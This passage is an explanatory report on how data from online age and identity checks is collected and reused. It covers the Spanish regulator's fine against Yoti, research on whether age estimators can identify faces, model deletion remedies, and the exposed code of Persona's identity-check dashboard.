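# How data from online age and identity checks gets reused

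## What age and identity checks collect, and how the data comes to be reused

Age assurance is any method of establishing a website or app user's age, or whether they are above a set age. Some methods read an identity document, some estimate age from a face, and some use what a company already knows about an account. An identity check confirms who the person is, usually by comparing a selfie with an identity document. Banks ran identity checks on their customers well before websites began asking the general public for faces and documents. These checks usually collect much more than the single fact a website needs, and whoever keeps the extra data can use it for other purposes.

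New laws created most of the demand for age checks. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms that host pornography, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children out with "highly effective" age assurance. Dedicated pornography sites have had to comply since January 2025, and broader duties took effect that July, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media came into force on 10 December 2025, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, at least 27 states had laws requiring age checks for online pornography by September 2026, according to *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list maintained by the vendors' trade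 association, AVPA. The website State of Surveillance re-checked the list on 23 November and got the same number, which it reports in *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State* (2026).

The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas version of these laws on 27 June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Under the ruling, states may require proof of age for material that is obscene to minors, according to Vance's (2026) summary in slides on the Federal Trade Commission's website. But courts had blocked many state laws on social media by December 2025, according to the digital rights group EFF, which opposes age-check mandates. Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, lists three more laws due to start in California on 1 January 2027, with New York rules also coming.

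Most of the US laws do not prescribe a single method. A typical one covers sites where more than a third of the content is pornographic, and accepts either government identification or a "commercially reasonable" method that uses records such as a mortgage or a job. Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026) describes dozens of vendors entering this market, many of which began with "know your customer" checks for financial institutions. This matters for reuse because banks need to know exactly who a customer is and whether the customer is a risk, so a product designed for them will collect enough data to establish both, even when a website only has to check whether someone is at least 18.

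### Four kinds of check

The term "age verification" reveals little about what data a check collects. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications and found researchers using the term for everything from document validation to a birth date the user types in. They split each check into the evidence that goes in, the component that evaluates it, the claim about age that comes out, and the decision that follows. The evidence matters most for reuse, because a passport contains more personal data than a typed birth date, even though both can produce the claim "over 18".

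| Check | What it captures | What software computes | Who receives the evidence | What the website needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document with selfie | Photo of an identity document, or data from its chip, plus a selfie or video | Date of birth; whether the selfie matches the document photo | Usually a specialist vendor, sometimes the website | Over the age limit: yes or no |
| Face age estimation | Photo or video of the face | A numerical representation, then an estimated age | A vendor, or nobody else if the phone makes the estimate | Over the age limit: yes or no |
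| Age inference | Often nothing new: posts, searches, contacts, account history | A likely age or age band | The platform, which usually holds the data already | Whether to restrict the account or ask for stronger proof |
| Reusable credential | A document, a face or a bank login, once | A signed credential, then a proof for each site | The issuer of the credential | A valid proof of being over the limit |

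Document checks are the most reliable of the four and collect the most data. Lueks and colleagues point out that the verifier almost always learns everything in the document, and it often gets a photo or video of the person as well. The vendor typically had none of this data before. In one variant, the user instead logs in to an organisation that already knows them, such as a bank or mobile operator, which passes on their age. This spares the user another upload, but the organisation may share a name or full birth date when an age range would do, and it may find out which sites its customers visit.

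Face age estimation needs no document and no name. A model trained on faces of known ages converts the image into numbers and estimates an age from them. POST puts the average error of the best systems at around 2.5 years at the boundary between 16 and 18, so services set a "challenge age" above the real limit, commonly 25 for a limit of 18. An adult of 21 whom the software correctly judges to be 21 will then fail and have to prove their age another way. If the fallback is an identity document, the service ends up holding both a face image and a document for many of its youngest adult users, which largely removes the advantage of estimation.

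Age inference is itself a reuse of data. The platform takes posts, viewing habits or friend networks that it gathered while running the service and uses them as evidence of age. Users see no prompt and upload nothing. Lueks and colleagues warn that inference probably works better with more data, which gives platforms a reason to collect more and an excuse for keeping it. Inference can also use data from outside the platform. An Australian technology trial considered electoral enrolment, school year and email history.

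With a reusable credential, the user goes through the intrusive step of proving their age to an issuer only once. The phone stores a signed credential, and each website afterwards receives only a cryptographic proof. The issuer still sees the original evidence, and depending on the design, it may also be able to learn which websites the user visits. If the issuer hands out single-use tokens in batches, websites cannot link one visit to another, but the issuer could still recognise its own tokens if it saw them again. Designs that use zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a statement such as "over 18" is true, can prevent that too.

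### One check from camera to platform

Suppose a 30-year-old opens a site that has to check ages and chooses to prove their age with a document. Lueks and colleagues expect third parties to do most checks of this kind. The site asks a vendor for a result, and the vendor deals with the user and sends the result back. Copies of the user's data can remain at six points in this process.

1. **The request.** The site directs the user to the vendor, which typically learns which site is asking. Because the check and the visit happen together, no design of this type can fully hide the connection. The vendor's log may keep it.
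2. **The phone.** The user photographs the document and then their face. A page that uses the camera directly may leave nothing behind, but a picture that the user took beforehand and uploaded stays in the phone's gallery and perhaps in a cloud backup.
3. **The vendor's servers.** Software reads the text on the document and runs a liveness check, a test that a real person rather than a photo or a recording is in front of the camera. It then compares the selfie with the document photo. The images, the extracted text, the numbers describing the face and the match score are separate records, and deleting one does not delete the others.
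4. **The vendor's suppliers.** A cloud host, a firm of human reviewers or a database that confirms document numbers may each receive part of the file.
5. **The website.** It needs only the answer, though it will often store that answer against an account so as not to ask again. Lueks and colleagues see this as a pressure towards accounts on sites that people used to visit without one.
6. **The appeal.** If the software wrongly refuses the user, the remedy may be to send the document to the website's support staff. The website then holds the very image that hiring a vendor was supposed to keep away from it.

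A vendor's promise to delete images promptly may therefore be true but cover only part of one item on this list. The retention period (how long a holder keeps data before deleting it) can differ at every point.

European data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how data is used, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the website would usually be the controller and the vendor its processor, as long as the vendor follows the website's instructions. If the vendor also uses the selfies for its own research, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose, and it needs its own legal justification. Users cannot see any of this on their screens. The research literature is not much help either, since Ma and colleagues found that it rarely connects institutions to failures of the system or to remedies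 for users.

### Images, templates and searches

A face template is a string of numbers that software computes from a face image so that it can compare the face with others. Anyone who deletes the image but keeps the template can still recognise the person. If they keep the image, they can also compute a new template from it whenever a better recognition model becomes available.

Age estimation software also turns a face into numbers, but it does not compare that face with anyone else's. According to POST, UK law therefore generally does not treat the data as "special category" biometric data, which gets stricter protection when it is used to identify a person. Lueks and colleagues, however, regard biometric data as highly sensitive and reject the claim that submitting it for age checks is privacy-friendly in general. In practice, the disagreement depends on whether the photograph is deleted,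 because until then a different program can use it for facial recognition.

Face recognition takes two forms. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored face to confirm a claimed identity, as when a selfie has to match the photo on a licence. One-to-many search compares a face with every face in a database to find out who it is. False matches are much more likely in a search. If a system wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, a search through *N* strangers' photos produces about *f* × *N* false matches on average. At an illustrative error rate of one in a million, a one-to-one check wrongly accepts an impostor about once in a million attempts, while a search through 50 million photos returns about 50 wrong people. Both can use the same software and photographs, so an organisation that has gathered millions of faces for one-to-one checks could start searching them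 without collecting anything new.

### Function creep and purpose limitation

Critics usually call a shift like that function creep, meaning the gradual use of data or a system for purposes other than the original one. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does.

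Under that definition, a change is transformative when it alters the nature of the system, so a vendor that simply checks more people's ages does not count as function creep. The change is imperceptible when each step looks like a small extension of the last and nothing prompts anyone to stop and decide. It is contestable because it happened without the debate that a change of that size should have had. Lueks and colleagues give the example of a tool that verifies age online, which could equally verify residence status, gender or nationality. Adding residence status is one more form field to the engineer, but it turns the user's age check into an immigration check.

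An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects to treating such changes as exceptions, arguing that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and that the risk is present whenever anyone holds data. This seems to correct the emphasis rather than refute Koops, whose definition settles which changes the term covers but not how often to expect them. The frequency matters when choosing a remedy, because rules that catch occasional deviations may not be enough if the temptation to reuse data is constant.

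The main legal barrier in Europe is purpose limitation, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out in Article 5(1)(b). Organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The rule does not forbid every new use. Article 6(4) lists what a controller must weigh in deciding whether a new purpose is compatible:

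- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the organisation;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it falls into a special category;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

If a vendor wanted to use age-check selfies to build a fraud detector, the new use would probably fail the GDPR's compatibility test. The two purposes are only loosely related, the user had little choice about handing over the picture, and a fraud flag could shut them out of other services. Pseudonymisation would not help much because the data is a face. But the test does not apply if the person consents to the new use or a law authorises it. The GDPR requires that consent be freely given and that the law be necessary and proportionate to certain public aims.

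The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied these rules to age checks in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025). It mainly demands that a check not give service providers additional means to identify, locate, profile or track people, or to serve purposes unrelated to age. In the Board's example, someone who proves their age to watch adult content would not expect the provider to use the process to work out their identity or precise location. The Board wants contracts and policies that limit reuse and technical measures that make it harder.

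Under the Board's recommendations, a third party can examine the evidence and give the website a token that reads "over" or "under". Users should learn before any processing starts who the controllers and processors are, who else will receive the data and how long each will keep it. The Board favours processing on the user's own device and credentials with unlinkability, which means that two uses cannot be traced to the same person. It also suggests a no-log policy, under which nobody keeps a record of the personal data once the check is over. It says that security measures cannot replace these limits on collection.

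The statement is guidance on the GDPR and has no force in the United States, where protection varies by state. AVPA lists a Missouri law that prohibits verification providers from retaining identifying information, strict deletion rules in Ohio, and a Tennessee law that makes a breach of its data retention requirements a felony. Florida requires adult sites to offer at least one anonymised option. Deletion rules limit how long a company has the data, and purpose rules limit what it may do with the data during that time. Australia's minimum-age law includes restrictions on reuse written specifically for age checks.

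### Routes of reuse and grades of evidence

Data from these checks can come to be reused by four main routes. One is **training**. Developers of age estimation need faces whose ages they know, and a 2026 UK government study that POST cites found that a shortage of high-quality, representative data was the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness. A selfie paired with a verified birth date is the kind of data they need. Developers therefore have a strong motive to reuse data from checks, and a partly respectable one, since better data could reduce the errors that fall on particular groups.

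**Risk scoring** draws on the vendors' background in banking. A name and birth date from a document are enough to start watchlist screening, which compares a person's details with lists of sanctioned or otherwise flagged people. Vendors can also use other signals to score the user for suspected fraud. Someone who set out only to prove their age is then also assessed for trustworthiness, possibly without knowing it.

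**State matching** is when public authorities compare faces or personal details with records they hold or can obtain. The images may come from a company or from a government's own identity photos. A statute may expressly authorise the new purpose, so a search is not unlawful merely because people gave their photos for a different reason.

**Theft** differs from the other routes to reuse because the holder doesn't have to want a new use for the data, only to have kept a copy. The EDPB wrote that, given the number of providers now subject to age-check rules, "the occurrence of security breaches should be expected". Purpose limitation can restrain a vendor or agency that obeys the law, but it doesn't stop a thief, so data is certain to be safe from theft only if nobody keeps it.

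Claims about all four routes vary widely in how well they are supported, and public debate tends to blur the differences. Reuse is *documented* when a company's own admission, a regulator's finding, a court record or comparable evidence shows that it happened. It is *technically possible* when code, a contract or a privacy policy would allow it but nothing shows that anyone did it. It is *alleged and denied* when someone claims it happened, the organisation denies it, and the available evidence does not settle the matter. For example, if a privacy policy permits training on selfies, that reuse is technically possible, but it is documented only if there is evidence that the training took place.

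A lack of documented reuse offers limited reassurance, because outsiders can rarely inspect a vendor's servers. Lueks and colleagues note that the audits of these systems and the underlying software usually can't be verified either. A false denial can therefore look the same as a true one until a leak, lawsuit or investigation reveals records that were not public.

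## How Yoti used identity-app data to train its models

Companies that build face age estimation have plenty of training photographs of adults but very few of children, although the software exists largely to pick out children. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), the source of POST's remark about scarce data, reports that datasets of adult faces now cover millions of people. These datasets include police mugshots, celebrity pictures from the web and images that users submitted to companies. People in the industry told the researchers that datasets of children cover tens or at most hundreds of individuals. Some vendors will not say where they got their training faces because they consider this commercially sensitive.

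The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the largest test of age-estimation software, found that the lowest average error on visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks to websites and also runs a digital identity app, did best on people under 18. Its average error for ages 6 to 17 was about 2.0 years, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 in its own tests. Even with an error of that size, the software can judge a 16-year-old to be 18. Training on more photographs would fix only part of the problem, because people age at different rates and the software does worse on darker skin in poor light, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. The Department expects diminishing returns from extra data and found no solid figures for how much it would improve accuracy.

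The study mostly considers building a new database from volunteers. It compares a test set of under-represented groups such as children, a test set that represents the whole population, and a larger collection that developers could also use for training. One participant suggested that a representative test set would need at least 15,000 people, at about £50 each, or £750,000. Training data would cost roughly ten times as much. A body that certifies these tools had already dropped a similar plan because it could not recover the cost.

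The government already holds millions of photographs of faces with reliable birth dates. The study raises the possibility of saving money by using those held by His Majesty's Passport Office and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, but it also lists objections. The photographs lack the varied lighting, angles and expressions that training requires. People supplied them to get a passport or a licence, so developers would still need their consent. The study is exploratory, and the government has not announced that it will open either collection.

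On 10 March 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Yoti for relying on an opt-out to use its customers' faces for research. On 26 March, the Department published advice from lawyers on the volunteer database. They concluded that consent was the appropriate legal basis and that an opt-out could not provide it.

### The research setting in the Digital ID app

The Spanish decision, file number EXP202317887, concerns Yoti's Digital ID app, not the stand-alone face age estimation that Yoti sells to websites. Digital ID users upload an identity document and take a selfie, and can then use the app to prove their identity or age. Yoti is the controller for the app, but is normally a processor when it checks ages for a client's website.

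Yoti nevertheless used data from the first product to improve the second. In its account of the decision, the digital marketing news site PPC Land describes a box in the app's settings that Yoti had ticked in advance. Unless users found and cleared the box, Yoti could use their biometric data to train and improve its age estimation algorithms. Yoti confirmed in its documentation that "the default value is that data can be used for R&D" and noted that users could opt out.

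Yoti's data protection impact assessment, the document in which a company sets out the privacy risks of what it plans to do, gave a long list of material for internal research:

- face images with the time of capture, and video and audio recordings;
- month and year of birth, gender, country and document type, taken partly from identity documents;
- information about the user's device and behaviour, and some health-related information;
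- race and ethnic origin, which Yoti estimated from skin tone so that it could test its models for bias.

The list covered app users aged 13 to 18. In Spain the app required users to be at least 14, but at that stage it relied on them to confirm this by pressing a button. Most of the items on the list have some research use, and measuring bias is a good reason to want skin tone labels. But by adding those labels, Yoti also created a sensitive record of people's ethnicity from pictures they had supplied to open an account.

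Digital ID selfies are valuable because each one comes with a birth month from an official document, and because some come from teenagers, the group developers find hardest to recruit. At the UK study's rough price of £50 a person, collecting faces from 10,000 volunteers would cost a company £500,000. With a pre-ticked box, it could collect the same number from its users for almost nothing, as long as few of them noticed the box.

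Yoti also collected images through an online portal that required an adult's consent, and through Be In Touch, a South African family welfare organisation with links to schools. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was working with Yoti at the time, advised against the South African collection because of its data protection implications. Yoti sorted faces into 12 age bands, four gender groups and three skin tone groups, making 144 combinations, and finding enough images for the rarer ones would have been difficult by any method. Because Yoti drew on several sources, the Spanish case does not show how much of the model's accuracy came from app users.

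Yoti's default use of app data for research is documented in its own papers and in a regulator's ruling. That ruling covers only the identity app, so the fine is not evidence that Yoti trained its models on faces people showed to a website's stand-alone age check.

### Face templates, forged documents and location data

The AEPD also objected to how long Yoti kept data. When a user set up the app, Yoti made a face template and stored it for as long as the account was active, or for three years after the last activity. If the user changed their PIN or recovered the account, the app took a new scan and compared it with the stored template.

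The AEPD reasoned that the check for a live person ended when the account opened, so that check could not justify keeping the template any longer. Account recovery was a separate reason to keep it, but the AEPD considered it disproportionate to store everyone's biometrics when many users would never need recovery. Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations* objects that the AEPD never explained how an app could recognise a returning user without keeping something to compare them with. This is a fair point about face-based recovery, but a weaker defence of enrolling every user, since Yoti could let people choose between a stored template and another way to recover their account.

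Yoti also used images of documents it identified as fraudulent to train its fraud detection software, and could keep them for up to two years. The AEPD treated this as a new purpose that did not follow from checking the user's identity, and purpose limitation restricts such changes. Catching forgeries serves the public interest, and training a fraud detector requires examples of them. But a forged passport can contain the details of a real person, such as a victim of identity theft, and genuine documents that the system wrongly flagged would presumably have been kept too.

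Yoti kept videos from its liveness checks for up to 30 days. For five years, it kept each user's country, region and city, worked out from their IP address, although it needed the location only to decide which age rules applied. The AEPD found both periods too long. The location data had nothing to do with training, but it could link an identified person to a place years after Yoti had decided which rules applied.

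### The fines and Yoti's appeal

The regulator imposed three fines totalling €950,000, about 6% of the €15 million revenue figure it used to set them. It also issued three corrective orders, one for each violation, and gave Yoti six months to comply once the decision became final.

| Fine | GDPR provision | What the regulator objected to | What Yoti has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | Article 9, special category data | Making and matching face templates without a valid legal ground | Its biometric processing complies with the GDPR |
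| €250,000 | Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Keeping templates, videos, locations and forged documents too long | It keeps data only as long as the stated purpose requires |
| €200,000 | Article 7, consent | Switching on research use by default | Its consent meets the GDPR's requirements |

Yoti's use of app data for training by default drew the smallest fine. The AEPD considered it an aggravating factor that minors were among the users and that Yoti processed the data on servers outside the EU to improve a commercial product. It also rejected the opt-out as a remedy, because the GDPR requires a company to obtain consent before it starts processing, and a right to withdraw later is no substitute. Biometric Update observed that Yoti could fix this part of the case fairly easily by changing the app's design and default settings. Yoti would then get less training data, because fewer people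 tick an empty box than leave a ticked one alone.

Yoti told Biometric Update that it rejected the decision "in the strongest possible terms" and was appealing to Spain's High Court, the Audiencia Nacional. It said it had cooperated with the AEPD's requests for information but had never been told it was under investigation. It also stressed that nobody had breached or compromised any user's data. The AEPD's complaint was about how Yoti used the data, and the regulator had not accused Yoti of losing any.

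The fine is on hold for now. The regulator confirmed the suspension in April 2026, according to Lauwereys and Brandstätter (2026) in *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended*, and Yoti's chief executive said at the time that the company did not have to consider halting its Spanish service. PPC Land's *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (2026) reports that Yoti later decided to take the app out of the Spanish app stores rather than remove the face scan. September 10 was exactly six months after the AEPD published its decision, but the timing may be a coincidence, since the six-month compliance period starts only when the decision is final.

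Yoti said it withdrew the app from Spain because the ruling would force it to offer a way to authenticate users without biometrics, which it considers less secure, according to MLex's *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (2026). Existing users can keep using the app. *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security* (Burt, 2026) also describes the withdrawal as lasting until the appeal is decided. Yoti hopes to publish the app again if the court clarifies the law in its favour.

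AVPA, the vendors' trade association, took up the same point, arguing that the AEPD has in effect ruled that "consumers must never be obliged to accept a biometric as the only mechanism" for confirming that identity data in an app is theirs. According to Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*, AVPA predicts "profound consequences" for the digital identity wallet that every EU member state must offer by the end of 2026. Requiring wallets to offer an alternative to the face scan does reduce security if a thief can get into someone's wallet with a stolen PIN.

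However, AVPA's objection concerns the €500,000 fine. A vendor can require a face scan to open an account and still ask permission before training on it. Even if the Audiencia Nacional accepts all of Yoti's and AVPA's arguments about authentication, Yoti would need a separate defence for the pre-ticked box and the two-year collection of forged documents.

### When a face scan counts as biometric data

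The largest fine depends on a definition that regulators have not fully settled. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, data is biometric if it results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and can "allow or confirm" their unique identification. Article 9 imposes its stricter rules only where someone processes biometric data "for the purpose of" uniquely identifying a person, so whether those rules apply depends on the intended use as well as on what the data can do.

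Yoti argued that the Digital ID app authenticates its users and does not uniquely identify them. The AEPD disagreed, noting that Yoti had told users the face scan was meant to guarantee their identification. It accused the company of "particular negligence" for denying that the data was in the special category. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because the app uses one-to-one matching to confirm that the person holding the phone is the account holder, and the GDPR's definition of biometric data includes the word "confirm". In its guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the European Data Protection Board also treated authentication as covered.

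In 2022 the British regulator, the ICO, reached a more lenient conclusion about a different product, Yoti's face age estimation. It had examined the product in its regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop products under the regulator's supervision. The ICO decided that age estimation did not involve special category data because Yoti was not using it to identify anyone. It did not decide whether the numbers the software computes in the process are biometric data under Article 4(14). In its March 2024 guidance, the ICO suggested a broader reading, saying that data may count as biometric if it makes identification possible, "even if not your intention", however briefly the data exists.

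The Spanish and British positions diverge less than PPC Land suggests, because the AEPD ruled on a template that Yoti stored and matched, while the ICO ruled on an estimate that required no stored template. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices support the British view of simple classification. They exempt systems that detect physical characteristics only to classify people, for instance by age, and do not create templates to identify them. Spain did not take a stricter line on stand-alone age estimation in this case, but it could in a later one.

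Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tried to answer by experiment the question that the ICO left open. He is the paper's only author and, as the paper discloses, works for Sumsub, which sells identity checks and whose age estimator is one of the models he tested. The paper covers 14 models, not including Yoti's. Seven of them estimate age, some along with gender or race.

Marshalkin tested whether the numbers each model computes internally from a face could show that two photographs were of the same person. He set the threshold so that 1% of pairs showing different people would wrongly pass as a match, then counted how many same-person pairs each model missed. On the easiest of his three sets of photographs, a dedicated face recognition model missed 0.23% of same-person pairs, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. When the photographs were taken decades apart, or one showed the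 face from the side, every age estimator missed at least 80%. Standards for identity systems typically require a miss rate below 5%, at a false match rate a hundred times lower than his.

He concludes that age estimation models cannot identify individuals and that they perform "at or near chance". The results support the first claim if identification means a match that a bank or border agency would accept. The second claim is too strong, because a model that guessed at random would miss 99% of genuine pairs at this threshold, and Sumsub's estimator missed 27%. It had evidently learned quite a lot about how faces differ, though nobody had trained it to do so.

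In a second experiment, Marshalkin attached a new component to each model and trained only that component, using faces labelled by identity. Sumsub's estimator then missed 2% of genuine pairs among the easy photographs, down from 27%. It still missed 67% of pairs with a large age gap and 28% of those that included a side view. At the threshold the standards require, it missed 17% of even the easy pairs.

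Marshalkin argues that this modified system is a new face recogniser, and that the law should judge an age estimator by what it stores and does. That is a reasonable reading of the GDPR's definition, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about function creep, which often means building a new system on top of an old one. The standards he applies are also based on fairly demanding uses. With a false match rate of 1%, a search among 30 classmates would return on average 0.3 wrong faces, so a system that is useless for searching a country might still pick out a pupil in a school. The ICO's test excludes such cases because the data must identify someone without other information, such as a short list of candidates.

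Other authorities have avoided the question of what the model can do. Illinois law, which allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, depends on whether software scans the geometry of a face, and courts there have applied it regardless of the scan's purpose. In July 2025, France's regulator objected to age estimation cameras in tobacco shops as neither necessary nor proportionate. The cameras processed images locally and stored nothing, but they analysed every customer who walked in.

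What the age model can do matters less for reuse than it might seem from this debate, because whoever keeps the photographs it analyses can still run face recognition on them. A company could keep them and still truthfully say that its age model cannot recognise anyone. Yoti's research data included the images themselves. Marshalkin accepts that face images contain identity information, and notes that the GDPR treats a photograph as biometric data only once someone processes it with technology that allows identification.

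### YouTube's permission to train

To sign up for YouTube's likeness detection, creators submit a government identity document and a video of their face, which is much the same evidence that a strict age check collects. The tool looks for a creator's face in other people's videos so that the creator can ask YouTube to remove deepfakes.

CNBC reported in December 2025 that the sign-up form linked to Google's general privacy policy, under which Google may use public content, including biometric information, to train its AI models. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data. It said it would review the form's wording but did not intend to change the underlying policy.

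The terms permit this reuse, but there is no evidence that it has happened. Yoti's own documents, by contrast, described research use as the default. Google's denial may well be accurate, but it covers only the company's conduct up to the day it was made. Creators who rely on it have no protection if Google later decides to use the permission it has kept. Persona, another large identity-check company, also says that it does not train on user data. Such a statement is more reliable when the contract contains the same promise, because the company then has to change the contract before it can change its practice, which gives customers a chance to notice.

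European law would create further obstacles for Google. According to the legal advice in the UK study, consent has to relate to a single purpose and the person must be free to refuse. Google would find it hard to show that a creator who wanted protection from deepfakes had also agreed to AI training just because a linked policy mentioned it.

### What deletion leaves behind

When a company is caught training on data that it should not have used, the natural remedy is to make it delete the data. This does surprisingly little to the model. During training, the software shows the model a photograph *x* of a person whose age *y* it knows, measures the error *L* in the model's guess, and adjusts the model's internal weights *θ* slightly to reduce that error:

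*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*(old); *x*, *y*)

Here ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. The process repeats over a very large number of photographs, and the finished weights reflect all of them. The finished model has no link to the file that contained *x*, so deleting the file changes neither the weights nor how well the model estimates ages. The dependable way to remove the photograph's influence is to retrain the model without it.

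Likewise, a user who opted out by clearing Yoti's box could keep their images out of future research, but could not undo an adjustment Yoti had already made with them. Because permission to train is very difficult to take back, there is a practical reason for the GDPR's requirement to ask first.

The US Federal Trade Commission addressed this problem in its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The app had a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, which the company switched on by default for most users. According to the Commission's complaint, Everalbum also took millions of face images from users' photographs and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The Commission also alleged that the company kept the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to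 delete them.

Everalbum agreed to a settlement that imposed no fine. The order required it to delete the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the face templates it had created without users' express consent. It also had to delete any models and algorithms it had developed, even in part, with Ever users' photographs or videos.

There are reasonable arguments against always applying this remedy. An age estimator outputs an age and cannot normally be used to look up the people it was trained on, so destroying it protects those people much less than destroying their photographs would. If only a small share of the training data was unlawful, the company would also lose much legitimate work. A replacement model trained on fewer children might also misjudge children's ages more often.

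The stronger argument for deleting the model concerns incentives. A company that trains on data without valid consent wants the model and often has little use for the images after training, so an order to delete only the images lets it keep what it wanted. A regulator could reduce the waste by letting the company retrain on the data it obtained lawfully, if it had kept records of which images went into which model.

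None of the AEPD's three orders requires Yoti to delete or retrain a model. They concern the legal basis for its biometric processing, the validity of its consent and how long it keeps personal data. European regulators appear to have the power to go further, since the European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion on AI models that authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. If Yoti loses its appeal in Spain, it could pay all three fines, delete every image it took from the app without valid consent, and still sell age estimates from a model trained on those images.

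## What Persona's exposed code showed about watchlists and risk scores

Yoti used data from its own app, whereas Persona, an identity-check company in San Francisco, mostly runs checks under other companies' brands, and those companies choose what it checks. By August 2026 it had more than 4,000 clients, including Etsy, LinkedIn, Reddit, Roblox, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Vorkul (2026), in *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst*. It had carried out more than a billion checks by the end of 2025. An Etsy seller told Vorkul that she stopped a check when it asked for a photo of her identity card and a live selfie. She also found out that a company she had never heard of would have processed them.

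In February 2026, three security researchers found a readable copy of the code behind the dashboard that Persona's clients use. Besides age checks, the code covered watchlist screening, face comparison and reports to financial intelligence agencies. It is good evidence of what Persona can do for a client, but it contains no customer data, so it cannot show which checks any client ran, or on whom.

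### Discord's UK test

The chat platform Discord ran a limited test of Persona in the UK in January 2026. In a notice on its website, Discord told British users that they might be part of an experiment and that Persona would store their information "for up to 7 days". It also said that everything on identity documents except the photo and date of birth would be blurred. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts the archived notice with Discord's later assurances that face scans never leave the user's device and that vendors delete documents quickly, usually immediately.

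Discord gave those assurances in February, when it announced that it would put every account into a teen-appropriate mode by default. Many users were already wary because hackers had stolen ID photos from one of Discord's contractors the year before. Discord removed the notice about Persona around 15 February, according to heise online's *After user protests*. Both companies told Gioino that the test had lasted less than a month and had ended before the researchers found the files. Discord also told the technology site HotHardware that it had set the end date in advance, which would mean that neither the backlash nor the exposed code ended the test.

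Discord gave a different reason for not hiring Persona afterwards. Its post *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* says Discord had decided that face age estimation must run entirely on the user's device, and that Persona "did not meet that bar". The post also says that all data from the test was deleted once each check was complete. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told Gioino that the deletion was immediate and had nothing to do with the contract ending. These statements are compatible with the notice if seven days was the maximum and Persona always deleted the data sooner. But no outsider has inspected the servers, so British users must rely on the two companies' statements that the data was deleted.

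### The files on the test server

Companies usually compress a web page's code before publishing it, which makes it very hard to read. A source map reverses this so that engineers can find faults in the original code. On 4 February, a Persona engineer set up a test server and left its source maps open to the public, according to *Post-incident review* by Harris (2026), Persona's director of security. The researchers published their findings on 16 February at 2:30pm Pacific time. Persona's security team heard about them at 5:10pm and took the server offline 24 minutes later.

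By then the researchers had 2,456 files, totaling 53 megabytes, without having broken into anything. Harris argues that the leak was minor because anyone who opens Persona's dashboard already downloads the same code in compressed form, and because every feature in it appears in the company's public documentation or the dashboard. He admits that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test servers and had paid too little attention to how an exposure would look.

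Many reports described the server as a government system because its address was under withpersona-gov.com. Persona says the domain was its own test environment and has never had a federal customer or held customer data. The company was preparing to sell identity checks for federal employees, which requires a security assessment under the US programme FedRAMP. The exposed server was separate from the system that assessors had examined.

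The server's name, "onyx", prompted a more serious suspicion because the US immigration agency ICE had paid $4.2 million for a surveillance product called Fivecast ONYX. Persona says an engineer named the server after a Pokémon, and the researchers found no reference to ICE or Fivecast anywhere in the code. L33tz, in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web*, also found no sign that Persona held government contracts. The shared name is therefore the only evidence of a link. Song said the suspicion led to violent threats against Persona employees whom the researchers had named, some of them interns and new graduates. The researchers took the names down.

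### What the software can check

The researchers counted 269 separate checks. Some simply test whether a document or a selfie is genuine, and others look up the person elsewhere:

- **Watchlist screening** covers sanctions and warning lists.
- **Screening for politically exposed persons** looks for holders of public office, along with their relatives and close associates. Banks do this because such people are at higher risk of involvement in bribery.
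- **Adverse media screening** looks for reports that connect the person with any of 14 categories of trouble, including terrorism and espionage.
- **Face comparison** measures how closely a selfie resembles a listed person and gives the resemblance a score.
- **Selfie analysis** looks for repeated poses, backgrounds that match other users' pictures, and a face that seems the wrong age. One check is called "SelfieSuspiciousEntityDetection".
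- **Record lookups** include US death records, phone carriers and, through outside firms, cryptocurrency transactions.

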